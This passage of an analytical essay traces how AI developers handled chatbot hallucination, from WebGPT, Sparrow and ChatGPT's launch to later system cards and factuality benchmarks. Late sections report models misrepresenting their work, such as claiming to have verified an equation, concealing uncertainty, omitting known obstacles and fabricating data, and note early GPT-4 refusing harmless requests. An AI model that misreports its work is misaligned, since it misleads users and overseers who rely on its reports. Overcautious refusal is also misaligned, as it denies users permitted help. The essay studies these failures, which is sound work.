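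Google also scored replies on whether they were sensible, specific and interesting. Sensibleness alone was not enough, because a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" had scored 70% on it. Rewarding specific replies is reasonable if the goal is good conversation, but it is another measure that discourages abstention.

DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, went further in showing people the evidence. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) described Sparrow, a chatbot that searched Google and displayed its answer beside the passage it had used. Raters found answers with evidence both plausible and supported by that evidence 78% of the time. Since the passage could be wrong, some of the researchers also fact-checked 100 conversations. They judged around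 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true, but added that errors were easy to find for anyone who looked.

People who chatted with Sparrow rated it trustworthy or very trustworthy in about 70% of conversations, against 54% for a version without search or the extra training. These ratings covered whole conversations, so they do not show whether people trusted the right answers.

DeepMind also trained Sparrow to follow 23 rules, including rules against giving medical, legal or financial advice. People who tried to make it break a rule succeeded only 8% of the time. But the training did not help with the rules on medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspected this was partly because Sparrow often found convincing search results to support its answers on medical and financial topics. They wrote that the rules would need substantial expansion before real-world use.

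### The method behind ChatGPT

OpenAI built ChatGPT from a line of research that did not involve search. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 on example answers and rankings from about 40 contractors and called the result InstructGPT. Contractors then checked both models' answers to closed-domain tasks, such as summaries, for information that the supplied text did not contain. GPT-3 added such information 41% of the time, and InstructGPT 21% of the time.

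The 21% figure covers only a small part of what people used the model for. In OpenAI's sample of prompts, 4.2% asked for summaries and 2.6% asked questions about a supplied text, while 12.4% were open questions. Ouyang and colleagues used TruthfulQA to measure open-domain truthfulness, so they had no rate of invented facts for the kind of question people would soon ask ChatGPT.

OpenAI also used different standards to train the model and to evaluate it. In training, it put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when they conflicted. In the final evaluations, contractors put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the researchers said they really cared about. The standards differed because the researchers had not yet worked out when a model should refuse a request. As a result, the model was rewarded in training for some answers that would score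 worse in the evaluations.

The InstructGPT paper includes examples of the model's mistakes. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model went along with the premise and attributed several theories to "some experts". Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied at length that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The hedging was badly placed, since the pumpkin question has a fairly obvious answer and the sock question rests on a false premise. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model hedged too much because they had told contractors to reward humility. The raters in *Relying on the Unreliable* slightly disliked hedges, so raters' instructions may matter as much as their tastes.

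| System | What people judged | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Whether answers to TruthfulQA questions were true | 75% were true | OpenAI launched ChatGPT without citations |
| LaMDA | Whether a known source supported the factual claims | 73.2% of responses had support | Google opened a limited version to the public |
| Sparrow | Whether the answer was plausible and the evidence supported it | 78% passed | DeepMind called for more work before real-world use |
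| InstructGPT | Whether the answer added to a supplied text | 21% did | OpenAI used nearly the same methods for ChatGPT |

These percentages can't be used to rank the four systems because the questions and standards differed. They describe the models' output, and none of the papers measured how often an ordinary user would catch a false answer.

Developers also had no agreed standard for how many false answers were too many. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) had proposed one in *Truthful AI*, but they took no measurements of their own. Most of them worked at Oxford, but William Saunders was at OpenAI and also contributed to WebGPT. They argued that rules against human lying often depend on intent, which is hard to apply to a machine. They added that a rule requiring proof of harm would be expensive to enforce and would miss people who never realised they had been deceived.

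Evans and colleagues therefore wanted AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. They proposed that institutions evaluate systems before and after release, with a minimum standard that could rise as the technology improved. They also worried that political interests could capture whoever judged what was true.

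By this standard, WebGPT arguably made ChatGPT's errors harder to excuse, because a company is more at fault for a model's falsehood if another of its models can avoid it by searching. But it is hard to trace any product decision to the proposal. Nakano and colleagues cited it and wrote that a substantial gap remained between its principles and the specific criteria developers need for training.

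### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Much less is public about the release decisions. Most of what is known comes from interviews that people gave, some anonymously, after ChatGPT had succeeded. These interviews are decent evidence that a particular person held a view, or later claimed to have held it. They don't show how many colleagues agreed, and people who know how a decision turned out may misremember what they thought beforehand.

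In August 2022, Google released a limited version of LaMDA to consumers through an app called AI Test Kitchen, but did not release the full model to the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* draws on interviews with six current and former employees of Google and Meta. A former Google researcher said many people at the company were nervous about replacing a page of links with a single authoritative answer, and that Google did not want the responsibility of giving one. Chatbots often got facts wrong and changed their answers when users reworded a question.

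Worry about false answers was only one of Google's reasons to wait, and how much it mattered is unclear. A single answer leaves less room for advertisements and could increase the company's liability if it proved harmful. Some employees complained that fear of bad publicity kept new technology from becoming a product. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, thought Google lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, said the company had planned a full release by the end of 2022, so it may not have meant to wait much longer.

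The evidence from Microsoft is better in one respect, because employees put their concerns in writing before the company released a chatbot. A New York Times report, excerpted in Picciano's *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!*, describes several documents from around May 2022. In them, ethicists and other employees warned that the technology behind a planned chatbot could fill Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken critical thinking and "erode the factual foundation of modern society". Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine the following February.

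These warnings cannot be a product of hindsight, but they are broad. A hallucination can mislead a user without anyone intending to deceive, unlike a flood of disinformation on Facebook. The concern about critical thinking is closer to overreliance. The excerpt also omits how many employees signed the documents and what Microsoft's managers replied.

Meta released two language models in 2022, and both were poorly received. In August it released a chatbot called BlenderBot, and kept it online even after the chatbot made racist comments. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, later called BlenderBot boring and said this was because Meta had made it safe. In November, Meta released Galactica, which summarised scientific research, and took it down after three days amid criticism that the summaries were inaccurate and sometimes biased.

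OpenAI launched a chatbot with a similar weakness in the same month and kept it online. A Google employee quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer said people saw OpenAI as newer and more exciting, with "fewer sins to pay for" than the big companies. That perception may partly explain the difference. Errors in a tool for summarising science are also more likely to reach scientists, who can recognise them, than errors in a chatbot people use for recipes and homework.

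### How OpenAI decided to launch

OpenAI started building what became ChatGPT in early 2022. According to Kahn, a team thought conversation would be a good way to improve its models, because people's replies would show when an answer had worked. The first testers were lukewarm and, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, weren't sure what to talk to it about. The company then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right training data. It went back to the general chatbot and released it almost as a Hail Mary, said Brockman, who admitted he hadn't known whether it would work.

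Later recollections of the testing are more favorable. Liam Fedus, an OpenAI scientist, told The Verge (2024) that about 10% of the early test group used the chatbot every day, though he could not recall exact figures. Two testers, both company founders, used it for 12 to 16 hours a day. The team later saw this as a sign that people would keep using it. In mid-November, Schulman made the final decision to launch on November 30, and the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans to prepare.

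Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the clearest statement that the company's leaders knew about the false answers. "When you asked it a factual question, it gave you a wrong answer," he told MIT Technology Review in October 2023, as quoted in Business Insider's *We didn't think ChatGPT was very good when we released it* (2023). He had not known whether the chatbot was any good, and he had expected people to find it boring.

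Sutskever was speaking eleven months after the launch, when he could easily admit that he had underestimated a hit. He gave no error rate, and he can't have meant that every factual answer was wrong. Still, it is revealing that he remembered worrying about boredom and not about harm. People find a chatbot unimpressive if they notice its mistakes, so he seems to have assumed that they would notice them. He said people were hooked instead by the feeling that the computer understood them. Users who feel understood may be less likely to check an answer.

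OpenAI's staff called the launch a "low-key research preview". In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that ChatGPT was a more polished version of a two-year-old technology and a way to fix some of its flaws with public feedback. Fedus said the company hadn't wanted to oversell it as a fundamental advance. The launch was so low-key that many employees not directly involved, including some who worked on safety, did not notice it, according to a November 2023 press account quoted by Willison (2023).

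OpenAI's board did not know about ChatGPT's launch in advance either, according to Helen Toner, then a director. In a video deposition played to jurors in May 2026, she testified that the board learned of it from social media. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that the testimony came in Elon Musk's lawsuit, in which he sought to prove that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. Toner presented the episode as part of a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight.

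Sworn testimony carries more weight than an anonymous interview, but Toner was speaking more than three years later. She was also a party to the dispute, having served on the board that briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. If she is right, the nonprofit board meant to oversee the company had no chance to ask about false answers before the public saw them. It might well have approved the launch anyway. Managers may not have thought a small preview of a two-year-old technology needed the board's attention.

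### What OpenAI told the public

OpenAI (2022) disclosed the problem in its launch announcement, listing as the first limitation that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". The chat page also warned that the system might occasionally produce incorrect information. Neither notice gave an error rate, so readers could not tell how often to expect wrong answers.

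The announcement gave three reasons why a fix was hard:

1. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth. The reward depended only on trainers' rankings.
2. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly.
3. Imitating people's answers misled the model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows and not on what the person writing the example knows. This is the mechanism that Schulman later explained at Berkeley.

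All three are real difficulties, but they don't show that OpenAI had done everything it could. WebGPT and Sparrow had already given raters quoted sources to check answers against, an imperfect source of truth but better than none. The second reason describes a trade-off, so the developer still has to choose how many good answers to give up for each bad one avoided. OpenAI did not say how it made that choice.

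OpenAI also credited its training with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs. Its example was a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT replied that Columbus was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506. This is a clear improvement, but users would catch such an absurd error themselves.

### Release early or wait

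OpenAI argued that releasing ChatGPT would teach the company things it could not learn in the laboratory. It asked users to report problems, particularly harmful answers in ordinary use, and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, said the company was watching how people used and misused the chatbot and quickly changing it to address evident harms, according to Deccan Herald's *ChatGPT has a devastating sense of humour*. Others in the field agreed that, once developers had dealt with the predictable risks, release was the only way to assess real-world harm.

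This argument has some merit. Contractors are not typical users, and OpenAI generally told the InstructGPT contractors to skip evaluations where they lacked the expertise. Real users ask about their own illnesses, debts and homework, and no test set covers all of it. Waiting also leaves people without a tool that many of them find useful.

The argument for waiting was that large numbers of people could encounter inaccurate information and other harms before safety specialists had studied the risks. Some AI ethicists made this argument about the larger companies as they hurried to respond to ChatGPT, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Nakano and colleagues' earlier concern about overreliance also favors waiting, as does the proposal by Evans and colleagues to evaluate systems before release.

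For hallucination in particular, I think the case for waiting was the stronger one.

Users can report only the errors they notice. A tenant who believes a wrong deadline has no reason to send feedback, so the reports will mostly be about rude, absurd or obviously broken answers. Feedback can also push a product towards what people like instead of what is true. When Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the LaMDA paper, first applied user feedback at his start-up Character.AI, engagement rose by more than 30%, but that figure does not measure accuracy.

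Someone has to check a sample of answers to find the errors that users miss. DeepMind's researchers did this with 100 Sparrow conversations, and they did not need a public launch to do it.

OpenAI could also have released ChatGPT more gradually. Google had done so with AI Test Kitchen, and OpenAI had picked users of its earlier models from a waiting list for most of the InstructGPT project. A waiting list would have let OpenAI learn from real use while limiting how many people relied on the answers. Instead, it let anyone sign up. Some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to the account Willison quotes. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days.

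## Inside developers after ChatGPT

At a Google all-hands meeting in December 2022, within two weeks of ChatGPT's launch, one of the top-rated employee questions was whether the company had missed an opportunity, since it had had LaMDA for a while. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI division, replied that Google had similar technology but that a mistake would hurt it more, because people have to trust the answers they get from Google. Dean said the company faced more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and was moving more conservatively, according to the CNBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*.

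Dean also warned that such models "can make stuff up". His example, quoted in 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023*, was a model that, when uncertain, states that elephants lay the largest eggs. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reported that Google would, for the time being, keep its language models mostly behind the scenes in its search engine, where they helped it recognise when a person might need personal help.

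These remarks are better evidence about Google's caution than the later interviews, because the executives made them before anyone knew how the race would turn out. But the executives were answering employees who thought Google had been slow, so they had a motive to make the delay sound principled.

Reputational risk is also a poor measure of harm to users. A company's reputation suffers when people notice a mistake, so a company worried mainly about its reputation will work hardest on embarrassing errors, such as the elephant's eggs. A tenant who loses her home because a chatbot gave her the wrong deadline may never learn of the error, so the company's reputation may not suffer.

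Dean also distinguished between kinds of risk and, at least in one sentence, treated accuracy as separate from safety. He said factual accuracy mattered most for products like search, while "bias and toxicity and safety issues" were also paramount for other products.

### Bard

Google announced a chatbot called Bard in February 2023. In Google's demonstration, a user asked which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old. One of Bard's answers was that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. Astronomers pointed out that another telescope had done so in 2004. Reuters reported that Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value that day, which lends some support to what Dean had said about reputation. Google had chosen the example and had good reason to check it, so the episode also shows how easily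 people who don't know a subject can miss a plausible falsehood.

Employees questioned Pichai again at an all-hands meeting on 2 March, after a demonstration that Mollman (2023), drawing on CNBC's account, describes as "demoralizing". Google responded that Bard was an AI companion, not a search engine. This sidestepped the problem Pichai and Dean had raised in December, since people may expect less accuracy from a companion. However, Bard still answered factual questions, and Google had used one to advertise it.

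Some employees thought Google should not release Bard. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that one had written "please do not launch" in an internal post that nearly 7,000 colleagues saw. Others said Bard's advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash, and that its advice on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death.

Bloomberg also reported that the head of the team reviewing Google's AI products had overruled a risk evaluation before the March release. Members of her team had written that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. She replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch. The accounts differ about who made the decision, but in both, Google released Bard despite knowing about the reviewers' concerns.

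These reports do not show how often Bard gave dangerous advice. Employees testing a product look for failures, and the 7,000 people who saw the post did not necessarily agree with it. The diving example is still worrying, because a beginner would be unlikely to recognise the mistake and so unlikely to report it.

In Google's defence, it released Bard more gradually than OpenAI had released ChatGPT. It called Bard an experiment and admitted people from a waiting list, at first only in the United States and Britain.

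Google later became more relaxed about errors in search. After the company added AI Overviews to its results, Liz Reid, the head of search, told another all-hands meeting that "occasional problems" would not hold back new AI features. Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search* reports that she promised to take thoughtful risks, test extensively and respond quickly when something went wrong. Google could only respond to errors that somebody noticed, however, and Dean had thought accuracy mattered most in search. Google's models had improved in the meantime, so its more relaxed attitude doesn't prove that its standards had fallen.

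### Bing

Microsoft announced its Bing chatbot the day after Google announced Bard, and its demonstration also contained errors. Dmitri Brereton, an engineer, checked the answers several days later. In one, Bing summarised a financial report from the clothing company Gap and gave an operating margin of 5.9%. That figure appears nowhere in the report, which gives 4.6%.

This was a closed-domain hallucination, and anyone could have caught it by checking the report. Bing searched the web and cited its sources, as WebGPT had done. The citations did not prevent the error, and they may have made people less likely to look for errors, as Nakano and colleagues had feared in 2021. Microsoft replied that it expected mistakes during the preview and needed feedback to improve the product. OpenAI had made much the same argument for releasing ChatGPT.

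Microsoft's own ethicists had warned it in 2022, and OpenAI apparently warned it too. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move more slowly, because the model might give inaccurate or bizarre answers without further training. OpenAI may have had mixed motives, since Bing's chatbot would compete with ChatGPT, but suppliers rarely tell a major customer that their product isn't ready.

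According to testimony in 2026, GPT-4 had reached users in India through Bing even earlier, before OpenAI's safety board had reviewed it. The safety board, which reviews new releases, is separate from the board of directors, on which Toner served. When a former OpenAI employee described the test to The New York Times in 2024, Microsoft first denied it, then confirmed that some Bing results had come from an early version of the model.

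The testimony concerns a missed review but doesn't establish that anyone in India received a harmful answer. It does weaken one of OpenAI's assurances. OpenAI said it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before launching GPT-4, but some people were already using versions of the model through Bing by then.

OpenAI also worried that competition would lower safety standards, according to the GPT-4 system card, and it asked forecasters with good track records how the launch might affect the pace of AI development. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow the race, as would a quieter announcement. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 anyway. It added that recent launches had shown that quiet announcements have limited effect when the public can easily use a new ability, which matches what happened with ChatGPT.

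### What the GPT-4 system card measured

The GPT-4 system card lists 12 safety challenges, beginning with hallucinations and ending with overreliance. The others include weapons, privacy and cybersecurity. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, and then recruited more than 50 outside experts to look for problems. They included specialists in law, healthcare, chemistry and nuclear risk. OpenAI conceded that its choice of experts probably favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI companies.

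The GPT-4 system card warns that a more truthful model may be more dangerous, because people who find it right about subjects they know come to trust it on other subjects. Magnus's test of ChatGPT on an obscure philosophical thesis shows how this trust can mislead someone. OpenAI also found GPT-4's errors more convincing than those of earlier models, partly because it wrote in an authoritative tone and often surrounded false details with accurate ones.

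To measure open-domain hallucination, OpenAI collected real-world answers flagged as false, reviewed them, and wrote a correct version where it could. It then compared GPT-4's answers with the correct ones. For closed-domain hallucination, it used human raters and GPT-4 to look for added information.

GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than OpenAI's latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding open-domain hallucinations, and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones. These are large gains, but the card leaves out the scores. The separate *GPT-4 Technical Report* charts accuracy by topic for the open-domain comparison. The scores matter because the significance of a gain depends on the starting point. The table shows three hypothetical cases for the 19-point gain, assuming that the score is the share of answers without a hallucination. If users missed half of GPT-3.5's errors, the last column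 gives the share of GPT-4's errors they would have to miss for the number of undetected errors to stay the same.

| GPT-3.5 score | GPT-4 score | Errors per 100 answers | Reduction in errors | Share missed at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 59% | 60 → 41 | 32% | 73% |
| 60% | 79% | 40 → 21 | 48% | 95% |
| 80% | 99% | 20 → 1 | 95% | None; GPT-4 is safer even if users miss every error |

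In the first case, users would cancel out the improvement by becoming only moderately less careful. In the last, they could stop checking altogether and still be better off than before. So OpenAI's warning about more truthful models is a serious practical concern in the first case and almost irrelevant in the last, and readers can't tell from the card alone which case applies.

The card does give absolute rates for toxic text. On prompts that tend to provoke it, GPT-4 produced it 0.73% of the time and GPT-3.5 produced it 6.48% of the time. The card also gives an accuracy of about 60% on TruthfulQA, compared with 30% for an earlier version. However, this was a multiple-choice form of the test, so the model had no opportunity to make up a court case or a birthday.

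OpenAI may have had a reasonable motive for leaving the hallucination scores out of the card. It had built its open-domain test from known errors, so the failure rate was probably much higher than in everyday use, and readers might have mistaken it for the rate across all answers. But OpenAI could have repeated the technical report's scores with that caveat.

To reduce open-domain hallucinations, OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false, then measured progress on flagged answers too. Both sets leave out errors that nobody noticed, which are the most likely to cause harm. The test therefore could not show whether GPT-4 improved as much on those errors.

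For closed-domain hallucinations, OpenAI had GPT-4 produce its own training examples:

1. GPT-4 answered a prompt.
2. It listed any hallucinations in the answer.
3. If it found some, it rewrote the answer without them.
4. It checked the new answer, and repeated the process up to five times if hallucinations remained.

OpenAI used the resulting pairs of original and corrected answers to train the reward model. The procedure is inexpensive and relies on checking an answer against a text being easier than writing one. However, GPT-4 could correct only the hallucinations it detected, and it could overlook the same kinds of error when it served as one of the judges in the evaluation. The human raters provided some protection against this, but the card reports only the combined 29-point gain.

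### Overreliance and the problem with hedging

The card describes several forms of overreliance. Users may stop looking for errors, supervise the model too little for the task, or use it in fields where they lack the expertise to spot a mistake. Over time, they may also lose skills or fail to develop new ones. OpenAI expected overreliance to increase as models became more capable and reached more people.

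OpenAI's main remedies were documentation and hedging, but some of its "early studies" suggested that hedging might itself encourage overreliance, because users come to trust a model that sounds cautious. A user who has seen the model hedge several times may assume that it always hedges when it is unsure, and so trust any answer given without a hedge. OpenAI noted that this assumption is false, since the model also hallucinates without hedging. Users might also stop paying attention to hedges they see often.

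This finding would be important if it holds up, because most proposals to make chatbots safer, including those of Kalai and colleagues, involve models expressing more doubt. But the card says only that hedging "may" have this effect, and it doesn't name the studies, describe who took part, or report how large the effect was. The experiments on hedging that other researchers have since published are therefore much better evidence than this warning.

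The two possible effects also call for different solutions. If people trust a hedging model too much because its hedges are unreliable, the developer should make the hedges more accurate. If people ignore hedges because they see too many, the model should hedge less often. OpenAI had already found that an early version of GPT-4 hedged too much and refused harmless requests, and it trained the model to refuse more selectively, partly to discourage users from disregarding refusals.

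OpenAI left much of the remaining work to other companies. It advised businesses building products on GPT-4 to explain the model's limits, tell users to evaluate answers critically, avoid implying that the model was human, and consider how changes to its tone or apparent personality might affect people. The advice is sensible because the same model may serve pharmacists in one product and schoolchildren in another. But OpenAI ran the most popular of these products itself, and the GPT-4 system card contains no figures on how often ChatGPT's users noticed its mistakes.

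### Where later documents put false statements

OpenAI continued to treat hallucination as a safety matter in 2025, though it increasingly described improvements as making the product more useful. Its system card covered o3 and o4-mini, two models trained to reason before answering. According to Techzine, o3 made more claims overall than earlier models, so it made more correct ones and more false ones. OpenAI did not know why and said that more research was needed.

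OpenAI launched a public Safety Evaluations Hub in response to claims that it was not taking safety seriously. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* reports that the hub listed hallucination rates beside results on harmful content and on how easily users could get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI said it considered such tests, among other factors, when making decisions about safety and release.

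When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it listed fewer hallucinations, better instruction following and less flattery as advances that made the system "more useful for real-world queries". An addendum that October concerned sensitive conversations but also reported absolute rates for a hallucination test, SimpleQA. The updated model answered 52% of questions wrongly, up from 49% for the August version, and its accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, so it declined about 4% of questions, compared with 5% before. These changes are small and may be due to chance. The low rate of abstention is more striking, since gpt-5-thinking-mini had declined about half of the questions on the same test.

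In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covered GPT-5.2, still included hallucinations under "Baseline Model Safety Evaluations." The same chapter included deception and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

By July 2026, the arrangement was different. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers hallucinations in a separate chapter, three after "Model Safety." OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, also separates the two. So does the October update for two smaller models, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which puts hallucinations between health and alignment (getting a model to act as its developers and users intend).

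Moving hallucination out of "Model Safety" is weak evidence that OpenAI stopped regarding it as a safety problem. The hallucination chapter is still part of a safety document, and jailbreaks also moved out of "Model Safety" and into a chapter on robustness, though they are still clearly a safety concern for OpenAI.

Hallucination was the first risk on OpenAI's list in 2023, but it has since received less attention. The GPT-5.6 system card opens with the six most important things to know about OpenAI's safety work, and the GPT-6 Astra System Card opens with seven. Neither list includes hallucination. The Astra list covers cyberattacks, jailbreaks, alignment, monitoring and risky requests, among other topics. The Astra card's chapter on hallucination takes up about one page, while its chapter on alignment takes up about 23.

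OpenAI has a good reason for some of this change. Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk under its own framework, meaning that the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems. That risk justifies a long discussion of cyberattacks. Astra also made fewer factual errors than its predecessor, so OpenAI had less bad news to report. But more people were relying on chatbots than in 2023, and by OpenAI's earlier reasoning, overreliance should have become a larger concern.

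The one-page chapter has the same limitation as the GPT-4 tests. OpenAI took conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, had the new model, Astra, answer, and recorded whether it made any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. Astra made "substantially fewer" errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, with especially large gains when it spent little time reasoning. OpenAI chose these conversations because they are hard, and it rightly warns that the error rates should not be read as rates for ordinary use. The test therefore tracks progress between models but leaves the actual risk to users unknown. The chapter also does not report whether people notice the errors that remain.

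In marketing, OpenAI presents accuracy mainly as a capability. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, a launch announcement from September 2026, lists "Factuality" with professional work, coding and computer use as areas of improvement, and puts alignment under a separate heading. This isn't misleading, since customers have good reason to care about accuracy just as they care about coding ability. However, it draws attention to how many answers are right and away from what happens to people who receive wrong ones.

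All of these later documents come from OpenAI, so they can't show that Google or Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbots, made the same change.

### False statements as dishonesty

OpenAI now covers some false statements in the alignment chapters, as a form of deception. Whether a false statement counts as deception or ordinary hallucination depends partly on the model's written reasoning. Suppose a chatbot gives a tenant the wrong deadline. If the model treated the deadline as a fact in its reasoning, the error is an ordinary hallucination. If it noted there that it could not find the deadline but gave one anyway, it concealed its uncertainty.

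OpenAI looked for such cases before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. It took past ChatGPT conversations, replaced the final answer with one from the new model, and used software to judge the results, partly from the model's reasoning. Compared with GPT-5.5, the new model concealed uncertainty 10% less often and misrepresented the work it had done about 30% less often. OpenAI played down an increase in fabricated facts, saying they were very rare and its software was not good at identifying them.

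This method has an advantage over the flagged conversations because it starts with a sample of ordinary use, so an error can count even if no user noticed it. But the software can miss errors too, and OpenAI estimated that the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.5. That difference is large compared with a 10% improvement, although OpenAI compared two simulations with each other to reduce the problem.

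The most serious examples come from models that do work on a computer. In one case inside OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, when it had done neither. A user can look up a birthday elsewhere, but a researcher who reads that a calculation has been checked may have no reason to repeat it.

Astra did better in tests of this behaviour. In one, OpenAI gave models a task that would normally require a web search, disabled the search tool, and checked whether the final answer disclosed the failure. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose it ten times as often as Astra. On coding tasks chosen to elicit misleading reports, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions against deception that its products normally include, so the results do not show how often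 users would encounter the problem.

Progress has not been steady, and models' dishonest reports of their work now receive the prominence that hallucinations received in 2023. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting their work. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the system card lists this finding among the main safety points at its start. In September, OpenAI had also disclosed six incidents in which models hid mistakes or made up data, and it set out how it would report such cases in future, according to *"Not solved"* (Constantin, 2026).

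OpenAI gives two reasons for paying special attention to deception. A model that misrepresents its work is harder to supervise, and it may also tend to put finishing a task ahead of safety in other situations. Both reasons are persuasive, but they apply less strongly to a factual error such as a wrong birthday.

The distinction matters much less to the person who receives the answer, though. The tenant loses her home whether the chatbot concealed its uncertainty or registered none. The standard that Evans and colleagues proposed in 2021 does not depend on intent, so it would cover careless errors as well as deception. If developers concentrate on deception, they may get models to report uncertainty more honestly but do little about false statements for which the models register no uncertainty.

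Treating a risk as a safety matter can also affect a model's release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and models that cross them need stronger safeguards. Astra's cyber abilities triggered such safeguards even for use inside the company. Hallucination is not one of the tracked categories, so a high rate of false answers does not trigger the framework's safeguards, though OpenAI can still consider it when deciding whether to release a model.

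## Tests of models: measuring wrong answers and abstention

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its tests on flagged conversations, because the conversations are private. To compare models from different companies, researchers use factuality benchmarks, which put the same questions to every model and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. People often misread the resulting percentages. In September 2026, for example, a leading model had a published "hallucination rate" of 72.6%, although it answered two questions in three correctly and got only about one in four wrong.

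### How testers build a benchmark

Testers usually want questions that are hard for current models, since a question that every good model gets right can't help rank them. They often try draft questions on existing models and keep those that some models miss.

Each question then needs a reference answer that is clearly right. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe a draft question that asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases have, so a model could name a correct one and still lose the point. The final version asks for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. They dropped another draft question, which asked when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because it tested knowledge of one web page rather than of programming.

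A second language model usually grades free-form answers by comparing each one with a reference answer. For example, one question in AA-Omniscience concerns the heat content of a type of coal coke, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. Jackson and colleagues count an answer of 28.0 as wrong and an answer of 25 as partly correct, because 25 is accurate but less precise than the question required.

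Finally, testers decide how to score abstentions. Plain accuracy treats them like wrong answers, which Kalai and colleagues say encourages guessing. A tester can instead give abstentions zero and subtract points for wrong answers, or report abstentions separately. The choice can change which model ranks first.

### TruthfulQA and SimpleQA

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA in 2021. It has 817 questions that people may answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions about subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. People answered 94% truthfully, compared with 58% for the best model, a version of GPT-3. Larger models tended to do worse, apparently because they had learned the misconceptions better. Because abstentions count as true, the researchers also recorded whether each answer was informative.

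TruthfulQA suited models that repeated whatever people write. Post-training has since taught chatbots to correct common myths, and the test's questions and answers have been online for five years, so they can easily end up in training text. The test was also never a good measure of whether models invent facts.

OpenAI's SimpleQA, from 2024, tests that problem more directly. It has 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. Two people had to arrive at the same answer independently, and OpenAI favoured questions that GPT-4 had got wrong at least once. OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the questions had faulty answers or other problems. GPT-4o, then one of the company's main models, answered 38% correctly. The grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the last category allowed Kalai and colleagues to tell cautious models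 from ones that guess.

SimpleQA has also become a weaker test, because its questions are public and a model with a search engine can look up most of the answers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), tests intended to stay difficult for years now become too easy within months. SimpleQA's questions also lean towards trivia, whereas Jackson and colleagues wanted to test knowledge that people use at work.

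### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, introduced the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and one combining science, engineering and mathematics. A software agent drafted the questions from authoritative publications, tried them on models from many laboratories, and revised or removed any that were ambiguous or too easy. The models under test can't search the web or use other tools. They are told that they should answer only if they are confident and that it is better to abstain than to be wrong.

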